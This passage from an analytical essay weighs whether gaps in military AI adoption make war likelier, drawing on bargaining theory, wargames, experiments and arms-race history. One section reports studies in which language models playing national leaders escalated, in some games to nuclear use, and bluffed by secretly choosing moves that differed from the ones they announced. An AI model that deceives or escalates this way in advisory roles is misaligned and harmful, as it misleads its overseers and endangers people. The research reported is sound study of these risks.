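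The earlier example shows how strongly the declining state must suspect a shift before it attacks. If no shift is coming, it can count on 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5 in the second period, so peace is worth up to 1.5. If a shift is coming, peace is worth at most 1.1. Since war is worth 1.2, the state attacks once it is more than 75 percent sure of the shift, even if its rival offers it the whole prize today. If its rival offers only 0.9 of the prize, it attacks once it is more than 50 percent sure.

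AI adoption is a better example of a hidden shift in power than most military build-ups, because outsiders can see so little of it. But a rival will not fear a shift it has not noticed, so the danger is greatest when the rival has seen enough to worry but cannot check whether its fears are justified.

An attacker would also struggle to find the right target. It could bomb a data centre or a drone factory, but it could not destroy every copy of a model or undo the training of thousands of officers. If a strike delays the rival by only a year, the attacker has gone to war and still faces the same problem.

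Writers who expect a preventive war over AI mostly have much more powerful systems in mind. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's reasoning to artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) and finds a significant risk of war before one state builds it. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, consider AI that at least matches humans at a broad range of tasks. They think the absolute probability of war is low, and that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly than to prevent a rival's. One plausible reason is that a state with a monopoly already knows the technology works and may be able to use it in the attack.

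*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives several reasons to doubt that states would fight over superintelligence. Leaders may dismiss it as science fiction, cyberattacks might not stop it, and the two leading countries, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons. But a government might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, especially if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself rapidly. Powell's rule would still apply, but a government that expected to lose everything anyway might care less about what the war would destroy.

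The rising state could try to make its promises believable. In the example, it would only have to convince its rival that it would leave the rival slightly more than 0.2 of the later prize instead of 0.1. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) asks how the United States could do this if AI gave it a decisive advantage. The paper finds the task hard if adversaries are very confident that the advantage is coming and that the United States will use it against them. It considers the prospects better in the likelier case, in which adversaries are unsure.

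Fearon also points out that a rising state may benefit from giving away some of its new strength. European powers that won territory sometimes let their neighbours make compensating gains. The equivalent today might be to share an AI model, but this would provide only access, and the recipient could take years to organise itself to use the model.

Powell describes another reason for war, which does not require a shift in power. A state may fight if guarding against a threat forever would cost more than trying to eliminate it. This is a weak reason to fight over AI for now, since AI is a small share of the Pentagon's budget.

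### When both sides expect to win

Two states can also go to war because they disagree about the present military balance. Suppose A thinks it would win with probability 0.7, and B thinks it would win with probability 0.6. The two figures add up to more than 1, so at least one government is too optimistic. If war would do each of them damage worth 0.1 of the disputed prize, A will not accept less than 0.6 of the prize and B will not accept less than 0.5, so no division satisfies both. If the damage to each were worth 0.2, A would accept 0.5 and B would accept 0.4, so they could settle.

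They could avoid the war by comparing what they know, but each has reasons not to be honest. A weak state may bluff to get better terms, while a strong one may hide its plans so they will work. Fearon's example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win and refused to make real concessions over Korea and Manchuria. Japan's chief of staff put his country's odds at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately.

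Japan had better intelligence about the Russian forces in the region. It also knew how much a decade of reform and training had improved its own army, which few Europeans except its British allies understood. Telling the Russians would not have helped, because they had no reason to believe a boast and a detailed explanation would have given away the plan. Japan went on to win the war. Russian officers could count Japanese regiments but misjudged how well those regiments would fight, which is the part of adoption that outsiders find hardest to see.

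AI could make such mistakes more common. As Horowitz notes, nobody can directly observe how autonomous a system is. A demonstration impressive enough to convince a rival would also help that rival prepare a defence, and Russia made the Excalibur shell nearly useless in only about six weeks. Armed forces therefore have good reason to conceal excellent targeting systems, and may publicise poor ones.

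A government might even fight partly to change how others judge its strength. Fearon suggests that a rising state may seek a conflict to show that it is stronger than others think, and that a state in apparent decline may do so to show that it is still powerful.

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of essays by Kreps, Miles Brundage and others, includes a disagreement about whether a faster race would be safer. Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period in which states cannot tell how far their rivals have got, so a faster and more open race might be safer because everyone would sooner know where they stood. Brundage replies, in effect, that speed is dangerous because competitors cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's argument depends heavily on openness, and armed forces have little reason to be open about software that works.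 A fast race in secret would leave states unsure of their rivals' progress while still pushing them to cut corners.

Hidden strength may cause fewer wars than the theory implies. If it were a common cause, leaders facing a surprisingly stubborn opponent should sometimes conclude that the opponent is stronger than they had thought. Fearon wrote that he did not know of "a single clear instance" of this in any crisis, although leaders often changed their minds about how willing an opponent was to fight. Errors of judgement may therefore matter more than secrets, since a government that believes its suppliers' advertising can overestimate its own strength even when the enemy has not deceived it.

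Uncertainty can also make governments careful, because a leader who knows that nobody can judge the rival's software may hesitate to risk a war. A leader who feels sure after seeing an impressive briefing is more dangerous.

### More capable and more exposed

The side that is ahead in adoption may have more to lose if it is attacked first. Jacquelyn Schneider calls this the capability-vulnerability paradox in CNAS's *Digitally-Enabled Warfare* (2016). She distinguishes "digitally enabled" forces, which use digital systems but can manage without them, from "digitally dependent" forces, which have given up the alternatives. Schneider thought the United States was moving toward dependence.

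Her example is a radar that guides anti-aircraft missiles. The old analogue version is hard to read and needs a well-trained crew. A digital upgrade is easier to use and can receive targets from other sensors. For one such system, the Soviet-designed SA-3, the upgrade raises the advertised chance of destroying a target from 50 percent to between 72 and 99 percent. But the new radar connects to a network that an enemy can enter, and its operators may lose the skill to notice a false picture. In 2007 Syria's air defences did not react when Israeli aircraft flew into the country, and later reports suggested that a cyberattack had shut the defences down.

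If a crisis breaks out, both sides have a reason to strike first. The weaker side may see an attack on the stronger side's networks as its only chance. The stronger side knows this and may want to destroy the means of attack before the weaker side can use them. Schneider compares the problem to Japan's dependence on oil. Engines made Japan's navy much more powerful but also dependent on imported fuel, and the American oil embargo contributed to Japan's decision to attack Pearl Harbor.

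Fearon's model shows how large the advantage of striking first must be to rule out a peaceful settlement. Suppose state A would beat state B with probability 0.8 if A attacked first and 0.4 if B did, and each would lose the equivalent of 0.15 of the prize by fighting. A needs at least 0.8 − 0.15 = 0.65 of the prize to hold back, and B needs at least 0.6 − 0.15 = 0.45. These add up to 1.1, so no division of the prize would keep both from attacking. Now suppose A trains its staff to fight without the network, which raises its chance of winning if B attacks first from 0.4 to 0.6. B then needs only 0.4 − 0.15 = 0.25, which brings the total down to 0.9 and makes a peaceful division possible. Powell treats a first-strike advantage as another sudden shift in power, because a state that waits gives the other side the chance to strike.

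A force that gives up its old tools shows both that it has adopted a new system and that it has become vulnerable. If staff can no longer use the systems that Maven replaced, an enemy has one valuable target instead of several less valuable ones. A force that bought Maven but seldom used it would lose almost nothing if an enemy disabled the system.

A first attack on a network could also escalate a war unintentionally. Some satellites and communication links serve both conventional and nuclear forces. Trinkunas and Lin (2026) point out in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal roundtable on new technology and strategic stability, that an attack meant to slow conventional operations could look like an attempt to disarm the other side's nuclear forces.

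Schneider's argument has weaknesses. It assumes that attackers have the advantage in cyberspace, which she described as the consensus in 2016 but said might change. A cyberattack may also fail or work for only a few hours, and the attacker cannot fully test it beforehand without alerting the victim. Trinkunas and Lin note that cyberattacks and other new weapons in Ukraine have not performed as people predicted before the war. An attacker that disables half of a stronger rival's network may provoke the rival to retaliate using the other half.

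Fearon also doubts that the advantage of striking first has often caused war by itself. States usually live in peace for years with the same weapons before a crisis, and attacking first has political consequences. He thinks such advantages mostly make other disputes harder to settle, because they leave fewer agreements that both sides would keep. The paradox is probably most dangerous in a confrontation over something already hard to divide, such as Taiwan, where both sides would expect an early attack on satellites and data links.

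A force can also adopt AI without concentrating its capabilities in one place. Burdette et al. (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, recommend that the US military use AI for mass, deception, cyber resilience and mission command, in which junior leaders make more of the decisions. Thousands of cheap autonomous drones give an enemy no single target for a first strike, but they also mean more weapons operating without close supervision.

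### Short cuts by the side that is behind

A state that is behind can skip tests, as in the two-state adoption game. It may also let machines make more of the decisions. If its staff need ten minutes to approve a strike and a rival's need one, it can remove the approval step faster than it can retrain the staff. Finally, it may rely more on nuclear weapons, which can make up for almost any conventional weakness.

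Trinkunas and Lin list ways a state might respond if new technology threatened its nuclear forces. It could become willing to use nuclear weapons earlier in a war, plan to launch on warning (before the enemy's missiles arrive), or give field commanders authority to launch in case they lost contact with the capital. Horowitz adds that a faster conventional war could push leaders toward the same measures, because they may fear losing before they have time to decide anything.

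All these measures leave less time to discover a mistake. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the warning was false and reported a malfunction. Horowitz worries that a future officer might trust a better machine too much, or that there might be nobody on duty.

This example uses invented numbers to show how much one careful person can matter. Suppose a warning system produces a convincing false alarm once every five years on average, and any false alarm that the staff fail to recognise leads to a launch. If they recognise 99 percent of false alarms, the chance of a mistaken launch within 20 years is about 4 percent. If they trust the machine more and recognise only 90 percent, the chance is about 33 percent.

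Russian and Soviet nuclear programmes show signs of the behaviour Horowitz has in mind. In 2018 President Putin described an unmanned underwater vehicle that would carry a huge nuclear warhead, although outsiders disagree about how close it is to deployment. Russia may be interested in such a weapon because its conventional forces are weaker than those of the United States. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union also built Perimeter, a system meant to ensure that its forces could retaliate even if an attack had killed the leadership. Accounts differ on how it worked and whether it was ever fully operational.

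But falling behind does not force a state to do any of this. Leaders generally want more control over nuclear weapons, and in November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use them. A state that is behind can also buy decoys and jammers, or find an ally. NATO relied on nuclear threats for much of the Cold War because it feared Soviet superiority in tanks, and the two sides never fought each other directly. That record is only partly reassuring, because it includes the false alarm of 1983.

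Nuclear threats may also achieve less than a weaker state hopes. Trinkunas and Lin write that Putin's threats slowed the supply of some American weapons to Ukraine. Ukraine responded by building more of its own long-range drones and missiles, which it used against Russian oil facilities.

### How a gap could keep the peace

If both sides can see that one is much stronger, the weaker side has little reason to risk a war and will probably accept a worse settlement instead. In Fearon's terms, the two governments agree on the odds, so they can find a deal that reflects them. A large, stable gap may therefore be safer than a small lead that keeps passing from one side to the other.

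Clear military superiority restrains the stronger side less than the weaker one. The United States and Israel were by far the stronger side in the war with Iran, and they started it. Iran could still threaten tankers cheaply. Superiority keeps the peace best when the stronger state is satisfied with the status quo and the weaker one has no cheap way to hurt it.

Better information could prevent some wars. AI can sort through satellite images and intercepted messages faster than people, which may help a government see that a rival's troops are only on exercise. Trinkunas and Lin add that satellites can give leaders more time in a crisis, and that spying inside a rival's networks may reveal what it intends. If a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive and staff need 12 minutes to confirm the launch, software that confirms it in 4 minutes would give leaders 8 more minutes to think.

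Those minutes help only if a force uses them to think, and a force under pressure may use them to fire sooner instead. People may also disregard correct information, as the cases of the *Vincennes* and the Minab school suggest. An intruder who is only spying on a network may be mistaken for an attacker, because spying and sabotage begin with much the same steps.

Some new weapons may make nuclear use less likely by giving leaders another option. A precise conventional missile can destroy a bridge that would once have required a nuclear warhead. Trinkunas and Lin also note that Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, has used drones to inflict heavy losses on a country that has thousands. If other small states conclude they can defend themselves this way, fewer may want nuclear weapons. But leaders who believe a war will stay non-nuclear may be more willing to start one. Deterrence scholars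 call this the stability-instability paradox, in which nuclear weapons discourage the largest wars and so can make smaller ones seem safer.

Trinkunas and Lin suggest that new technology may also eventually help defenders. Protesters in Hong Kong in 2019 used lasers, masks and umbrellas to defeat surveillance cameras, and armies could hide missile launchers by similar means. Large numbers of small satellites would be harder to destroy than a few big ones. But Trinkunas and Lin say the contributors to their roundtable are pessimistic about the short to medium term.

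Slow adoption also has an advantage, because it leaves time for human judgement. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a bear set off an intruder alarm at a military base near Duluth, Minnesota. The alarm spread to other bases, and at Volk Field in Wisconsin the wrong signal sounded, indicating that war had begun. An officer recognised the mistake before nuclear-armed interceptors took off. A faster system might have launched them before the officer could intervene, although better technology might also have prevented the wrong signal.

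Slowness reduces the risk of escalation only if both sides are slow. If one side can find and strike the other's missiles within minutes, the slower side may conclude that its careful procedures would take too long and that it has to fire early. A slow force can avoid this if enough of its weapons would survive an attack for it to wait and see what happened.

### Hype, mistrust and second-strike forces

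Writing in 2026 on AI and strategic stability, Horowitz thinks that AI's effect on nuclear risk depends on how well people's beliefs about the technology match its performance, and on how confident a state is in its **second-strike forces**, such as submarines and mobile missiles that could survive a nuclear attack and retaliate.

Beliefs tend to pass through three stages. Horowitz considers the hype stage the most dangerous for stability, because people stop looking for errors. In 2003, for example, American Patriot missile crews trusted their system's identification and shot down friendly aircraft. A government might hand early warning to an algorithm even though there are almost no examples of real nuclear attacks to train it on.

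Failures may lead to a trust gap, in which people avoid technology that works. Union generals in the American Civil War preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles to faster breech-loaders that already worked well. A nuclear force at this stage might ignore software that could have exposed a false alarm. With experience, people's expectations eventually match the technology's performance, which Horowitz calls calibration. A little distrust may still be useful in missile warning because it keeps people checking what the system reports.

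Some technologies never go through the hype stage, and an accident can send a force back to distrust. The danger also depends on how fast AI improves. If it improves very slowly, armed forces will not think it ready, and if it improves very fast, it may be reliable by the time they use it. Horowitz sees the greatest danger in between, when enthusiasm is high enough for deployment but serious faults remain.

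A state that fears losing its nuclear weapons in a surprise attack may automate its launch decisions even if the machine is unreliable, because being unable to retaliate seems worse. A state that is sure it could retaliate has little reason to take that risk. Horowitz suggests that North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, could be more tempted to automate than the United States. Autocratic governments have an additional motive, because automation makes them less dependent on officers who might join a coup or refuse an order.

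AI could weaken that confidence by making hidden weapons easier to find. Drones could watch for mobile launchers on land, and sensors in narrow seas could listen for submarines. But an attacker would have to destroy nearly all of them at once. Suppose a state has 50 mobile launchers, and an attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. On average, 2.5 launchers survive, and there is about a 92 percent chance that at least one does. Even if the attacker has a 99 percent chance against each launcher, there is about a 40 percent chance that at least one survives.

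The real task would be harder in some ways. Launchers move while the attacker's missiles are in flight, and underwater sensors have limited battery power and must work in water, where signals travel poorly. In his essay for Kreps and colleagues' collection, Fearon argues that even much more advanced AI would not make a disarming strike reliable, because the attacker could never rehearse it realistically and the defender could use decoys and random movements. But the launchers' chances of survival may not be independent, since an attacker that broke into the network controlling them might disable all 50 together.

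Leaders may also act on fear of a strike that is technically impossible. Karl Mueller writes in the same collection that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about AI, whether or not they are right. A state that wrongly thinks its submarines have become visible may put its missiles on higher alert, and its rival will see the alert without knowing the reason.

Horowitz acknowledges there is too little evidence for even a weak empirical claim about how AI will affect nuclear stability. His account concerns nuclear forces, and he does not compare rivals that adopt AI at different speeds. Still, the stages suggest one way a gap could matter. The force that adopted a system first may have learned its faults through years of use, while a rival that rushes to buy a similar one still believes the seller's claims. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn found that people with little knowledge and experience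 of AI tended to be overconfident in it. A state that closes the gap in equipment faster than the gap in experience may therefore be most dangerous when it appears to be catching up.

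## What do wargames, experiments and past arms races show?

Researchers have tested these arguments indirectly, by putting experienced officials through imaginary crises, surveying experts and cadets, having language models play national leaders, and counting how often past arms races ended in war. A direct test would compare many pairs of rival states with adoption gaps of different sizes to see which pairs fought, but armed forces have not used modern AI for long enough for such data to exist.

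### The CSIS experiment

The closest test so far is CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, an experiment from early 2023. Twenty-nine players, each with at least ten years of experience in national security, made decisions for a fictional country called Green State. Green is bound by treaty to a small ally, Orange State, which disputes a stretch of sea with Purple State. Green and Purple both have nuclear weapons that could survive a first strike.

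The researchers randomly divided the players into two groups and gave them the same briefing, apart from one intelligence estimate. One group learned that Purple's AI was about as advanced as Green's. The other learned that Purple used AI, but not how much or for what. The researchers had scripted Purple to escalate in every round, whatever Green did, and did not tell the players.

In the first round, each player chose three responses to the crisis from a menu of 24 diplomatic, informational, economic and military moves, graded from 1 (mild) to 6 (forceful). In the second round, Purple fired about 40 cruise missiles at an airfield and a naval base in Orange. Half of them got through, killing as many as 20 Orange troops and four Green advisers. Players then chose a military response and which part of Purple's battle network to hit: its sensors, communications, data processing, decision-making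 or weapons. In the third round, Purple struck Green's satellites, early-warning radars, airfields and ports, and threatened to use nuclear weapons.

The two groups did not differ significantly on most measures. Both combined several kinds of pressure, and no player relied on military options alone. The groups gave similar estimates of the risk that their response would lead to nuclear use, and their first-round choices were about equally forceful on average. But they approached the crisis differently in ways the averages did not show, and they did differ significantly in the third round.

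| | Rival's AI known | Rival's AI unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1: mildest responses (level 1) | 10 | 4 |
| Round 1: mid-level responses (level 3) | 14 (36%) | 23 (60%) |
| Round 3: conventional response | Limited strikes | Significantly stronger strikes |

Players who knew about Purple's AI expected its sensors to detect even a weak signal, so they thought a mild response would be enough. Players who did not know about the AI used stronger moves to test what Purple could do. They also wanted more diplomacy and more surveillance, though some worried that Purple would mistake the surveillance for preparations to attack. By the third round they were arguing for "escalating to de-escalate", which meant hitting hard enough to make up for what they did not know.

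The third-round result is the best experimental evidence that uncertainty about a rival's AI can make a conventional war worse, but it could be due to chance. CSIS reported six main comparisons between the groups. If the intelligence estimate had made no difference, the chance that at least one of six independent tests would look significant at the 5 percent level would be about 26 percent (1 − 0.95⁶). The first-round counts are even weaker evidence, because each player made three choices after talking with the rest of the group, so one persuasive person could have shifted many of them.

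The findings of no difference are also weak evidence. With 14 or 15 people in each group, an experiment has an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect only if it is so large that the average player in one group chooses a more forceful response than about 85 percent of the players in the other. The game could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction, so it only weakly supports the researchers' conclusion that AI is as likely to stabilise a crisis as to destabilise it.

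More importantly for adoption gaps, neither group faced a rival that it knew to be ahead or behind in AI. The experiment varied what players knew about Purple's AI, but those who knew Purple's level also knew that it matched their own. They may have shown restraint because they felt equal to Purple rather than because they felt informed. The researchers recommend new games in which the rival has no AI, or more AI than the players do.

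### Two games with unequal sides

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a RAND wargame that came closer to representing unequal adoption. In its scenario, a conflict in East Asia, China, the United States and US allies all had many autonomous systems but used them differently. The Chinese side left many decisions to AI but still had crews aboard its ships and submarines. The United States and Japan kept people in charge of decisions and put more unmanned systems at the front.

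An account of the game by the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese institute, describes how the crisis escalated. China followed its AI's advice and sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American players could not see the point of this, and the blockade failed. China then tried to stop Japanese civilian ships from leaving port, and an unmanned cargo ship was sunk. When Japan and the United States sent unmanned aircraft to hunt the Chinese submarines, China shot them down.

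Japan and the United States then caused the game's first deaths by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, and China replied with a full-scale missile attack on their fleets near the Senkaku Islands. The fleets withdrew with casualties, and China declared victory. The American players said they would have considered attacking China's aircraft carriers if the game had continued.

RAND reports that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the wargame. The turn-by-turn account suggests that a slower misunderstanding, over how serious it was to attack unmanned ships and aircraft, mattered at least as much. China may have thought these attacks carried little risk because nobody was aboard. Its opponents saw a campaign they had to stop, and they hit a crewed target first.

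The researchers inferred that escalation is least likely when people make the decisions and machines face the danger, and most likely when those roles are reversed. A real incident fits the idea that risking machines instead of people makes escalation less likely. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American Global Hawk drone, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that the expected deaths would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. But the cautious side was at a disadvantage in the game, because it left China to decide when to escalate. The game was also run only once, with one set of players, so the Chinese side may have been aggressive only because its players were aggressive people.

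A much larger game deliberately gave players unequal technology, though it was cyber weapons rather than AI. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer put 580 players through a crisis between two nuclear-armed states. Some teams had a secret way into the enemy's nuclear command network, some knew their own network had a weakness, and others had both or neither. Teams that feared for their own network showed no immediate urge to strike first. Teams with a way into the enemy's network were the greater danger, because overconfidence in it encouraged them to attack the enemy's nuclear forces. A secondary danger was that vulnerable teams might hand launch authority to junior commanders or machines.

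The result counts somewhat against Schneider's capability-vulnerability paradox, because in this game confidence did more harm than the fear of losing a network. If the same holds for AI, the state that believes it is ahead may need closer watching than the one that fears it is behind. But a cyber exploit works only until someone patches the vulnerability, while an advantage in AI adoption depends on thousands of trained people, so players might treat the two quite differently.

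### The Hoover Institution games

A wargaming programme run by Jacquelyn Schneider at Stanford University's Hoover Institution has tested how people use military AI in a crisis between the United States and China. A player briefing from the Hoover Institution (2023) set such a crisis in 2026. In *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, Keating (2026) describes playing a version of the game in Washington in autumn 2025 with congressional staff and China specialists.

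Keating's group played the vice-chairs of China's Central Military Commission, who advise Xi Jinping. In the scenario, China and the United States had both sent warships to the area around Taiwan after a US arms sale to the island. A Chinese naval commander asked permission to switch on a new AI system that could coordinate the defences of every ship in the region, tell friend from foe and fire on threats. It had been right 95 percent of the time in tests, but nobody had used it in combat.

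The group switched the system on but required a human order before it could fire. All the other groups did the same, and kept to it however dangerous the crisis became. They had good reason to be careful. If ships met 20 unidentified aircraft and vessels a day, and the system had an independent 5 percent chance of misidentifying each one, it would make at least one mistake on 64 percent of days.

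A few days later in the game, the system malfunctioned and fired on a US ship anyway, killing American personnel. The accident was scripted, so it isn't evidence of how often such systems would fail or whether a human order would have prevented it. The players' reluctance to give up control is the more useful finding, because it conflicts with the prediction that leaders will let machines decide as soon as a crisis speeds up. But the players were staff and policy experts in a conference room, and an admiral facing incoming missiles might choose differently.

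Keating also quotes James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who warns that if the United States were so much better at integrating AI that it could quickly win a war over Taiwan, China might feel pressure to use nuclear weapons at once. None of these games tested that scenario. The players in Washington had an untested system and a rival of uncertain ability, but nobody told them they were about to lose.

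### Survey experiments on AI in a crisis

Survey experiments can reach more people than wargames and can change one detail of a scenario at a time. Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Algorithms and Influence*, ran two on American national security experts. In one, the experts read about a crisis in which either people or AI had analysed the intelligence. They were less willing to take military action when AI had done the analysis.

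In the other, a rival's weapon killed American troops by accident. The experts thought retaliation was more justified if the weapon had used AI than if only human operators had been involved. This doesn't necessarily contradict the idea that unmanned systems calm a crisis, because the two concern different events. People may forgive the loss of a machine more easily than the loss of a crew, but be less forgiving when a mistake is made by a machine rather than a person.

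Together, the experiments suggest that early adoption of AI could both slow and escalate the same crisis. A government whose intelligence comes from AI may hesitate to act on it, which gives diplomats more time. If its autonomous weapons then kill someone by accident, it may face stronger demands for revenge than a rival with older weapons would. Both effects depend on attitudes toward AI, which may have changed since 2022 as officials have grown used to working with it.

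In other experimental work cited by Payne, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) found that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible, because leaders have less control over whether they are carried out. A weak state could find such systems attractive, although they would make a response to a false alarm harder to stop.

Training may affect how people respond to AI. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point to identify a target. Each cadet made a first judgement, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change the answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education, drawn from an earlier survey of 9,000 people in nine countries. The cadets were less prone to automation bias, and their trust in the algorithm was better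 judged.

This weakly supports the idea that the dangerous gap is in experience rather than equipment. West Point's training may not have caused the difference, since the academy may attract people who were already more careful. Fewer than half of the 529 invited cadets completed the survey. They also answered in May 2025, later than the public, so they had more time to learn about AI's faults from ordinary chatbots. And cadets filling in a questionnaire have much more time to think than a reviewer with 72 seconds per target.

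### Language models in charge of countries

Some researchers have replaced the human players in wargames with language models. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), five models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic each played eight countries over 14 simulated days. All of the models escalated, sometimes suddenly and sometimes as far as nuclear weapons. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) found that models were more aggressive than human experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models in both studies are now long out of date.

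The best-known newer study is Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). Three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) played leaders of nuclear-armed states in 21 games. On each turn they predicted the rival's next move, announced their own and then secretly chose what to do, which allowed them to bluff. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. No model gave in or withdrew, although some reduced the level of violence. GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games but three quarters of those with a time limit, because it became far more aggressive when it was about to lose.

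It is not clear how much of this comes from the models and how much from the game. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) points out that models learn from a literature on nuclear strategy that contains far more about threats than about backing down. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) instead suspect that the rules of the game are responsible. In their game, the models found peaceful ways out of a border crisis, even when one side received extra nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when that side had orders to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and let the models invent their own moves, so they could not tell which feature made the difference.

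Simple instructions can restrain a model. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of the 2024 game by Rivera and colleagues with a small model from the French company Mistral. When they told it to think about ways to de-escalate before each move, its average escalation score fell by 57 percent, from 6.37 to 2.76, and it stopped using nuclear weapons. Making its answers less random cut the score by 48 percent. The crisis still got worse over the 14 days, but more slowly.

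Elbaum and Panter did not measure whether the calmer countries achieved their aims, and calm can have drawbacks. In *Artificial Instinct* (2024), a Taiwan crisis game from George Mason University's NSI, an AI team playing the US National Security Council was more cautious than a human team. China invaded Taiwan when it faced the AI team and backed down when it faced the human team. Each team played only one game, so the difference could be luck, but a low escalation score does not show that a decision was good.

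These simulations all test what advice a model might give. They show little about unequal adoption, because in most of them models play every side. Their results would be relevant to it if one state relied on such advice and its rival did not, or if a government that feared falling behind deployed a model without the instructions that restrain it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DoD's AI Balancing Act* (2025) warns that too much scepticism could give less scrupulous competitors an advantage. That may be true, but the same fear also drives states to race each other to adopt AI.

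### How often did arms races end in war?

Political scientists have studied how often disputes during past arms races led to war. In 1979, Michael Wallace, whose definition of an arms race Scharre uses, published a study of 99 serious disputes between great powers from 1816 to 1965. Of the 28 disputes that came during an arms race, 23 led to war, compared with only 3 of the other 71.

Critics soon objected that Wallace had counted most pairs of opponents in the two world wars as separate wars. When Paul Diehl combined such cases in 1983 and used a different measure of a military build-up, the connection almost disappeared.

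| | Disputes with an arms race or mutual build-up | Led to war | Other disputes | Led to war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace, 1979 | 28 | 23 (82%) | 71 | 3 (4%) |
| Diehl, 1983 | 12 | 3 (25%) | 74 | 10 (14%) |

In Wallace's figures, an arms race makes war about 20 times as likely. In Diehl's, a build-up makes war less than twice as likely, and with so few cases this could easily be chance. If build-ups made no difference, an increase at least this large would still appear about a quarter of the time.

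In *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997), Susan Sample tested Wallace's finding using several measures of a military build-up. Arms races between great powers were still linked to escalation, though less strongly than Wallace had thought. Many disputes that did not lead to war at once were followed by war between the same states within five years. Her later work found a much weaker link after 1945, and nuclear weapons are a plausible reason.

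These studies all began with disputes, so they could not count arms races that deterred a dispute from starting. *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles* (2005), by Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison, corrected for this by starting with pairs of states that saw each other as rivals and identifying the arms races among them. Disputes and wars were both more likely during an arms race. This is better evidence than Wallace's because it compares rivals with other rivals.

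Hostility between rivals could cause both arms races and wars. Suppose there are 100 pairs of bitter rivals and 100 pairs of mild ones, and that 40 percent of the bitter pairs and 10 percent of the mild pairs go to war, whether or not they have an arms race. If 60 of the bitter pairs and 10 of the mild pairs have an arms race, those 70 pairs fight 24 + 1 = 25 wars, a rate of 36 percent. The other 130 pairs fight 16 + 9 = 25 wars, a rate of 19 percent. Arms races would appear to almost double the risk of war, even though they have no effect on it in this example.

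Comparing only rivals reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since some rivals hate each other more than others do. In *Just Part of the Game?* (2011), Rider, Michael Findley and Diehl concluded that the link between arms races and war depends on the state of the rivalry and is clearest in long-standing rivalries. An arms race may then be partly a cause of war and partly a sign that a rivalry is getting worse.

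The statistics also suit AI poorly. They measure armies and total military spending, which a race to adopt AI may hardly change. And two states that build up at the same speed can race for years without either falling behind. Sam Bell and Jesse Johnson studied shifts in relative power more directly in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015). They estimated how far each state could have expected the balance of power to move, and found that conflict was more likely when the expected shift was larger. That fits the theory of preventive war, but their measure also relies on conventional military strength, not on how well forces use new technology.

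The United States and the Soviet Union had the largest arms race in history and never fought each other directly. Kempkey and colleagues argue that this was not because the danger was low. None of the smaller wars in which they backed opposite sides led to a war between them, partly because their leaders could talk to each other, recognised each other's nuclear red lines and had hours to decide. If AI cuts those hours to minutes, the Cold War is weaker evidence that rivals can get through an arms race without going to war.

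### Germany's fear of Russia in 1914

The arms race before the First World War shows that a government can fear a military gap before it exists. Russia rebuilt its army after losing to Japan in 1905. In the summer of 1914 it adopted the Great Programme, which would add about 470,000 men and many more guns to its peacetime army by 1917. French loans were paying for railways that would bring Russian troops to the western border sooner. This was a serious problem for Germany, whose war plan depended on defeating France before Russia was ready to fight.

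In the spring of 1914, Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, told the foreign minister, Gottlieb von Jagow, that Russia would finish rearming in two or three years. According to Jagow, Moltke saw no alternative to fighting a preventive war while Germany still had a reasonable chance of winning. Jagow refused to pursue such a war. A few weeks later a Bosnian Serb assassin killed the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, and Germany backed Austria-Hungary against Serbia, knowing that Russia might fight. In July the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, told his aide Kurt Riezler that the future belonged to Russia, which kept growing.

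Historians disagree about how much this fear mattered. Fritz Fischer argued in the 1960s that Germany's leaders wanted a war and used the crisis to start one. He put great weight on a meeting in December 1912 at which Moltke told the Kaiser that war was unavoidable and "the sooner the better". Fischer's critics reply that the chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, was not at the meeting and that few preparations for war followed from it. Others think Bethmann Hollweg took a calculated risk in 1914. They argue that he hoped Austria would defeat Serbia quickly without a wider war, but was more willing to risk one because he thought a war with Russia would only become harder to win. Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) spreads responsibility more widely, among governments that all took risks and misread each other.

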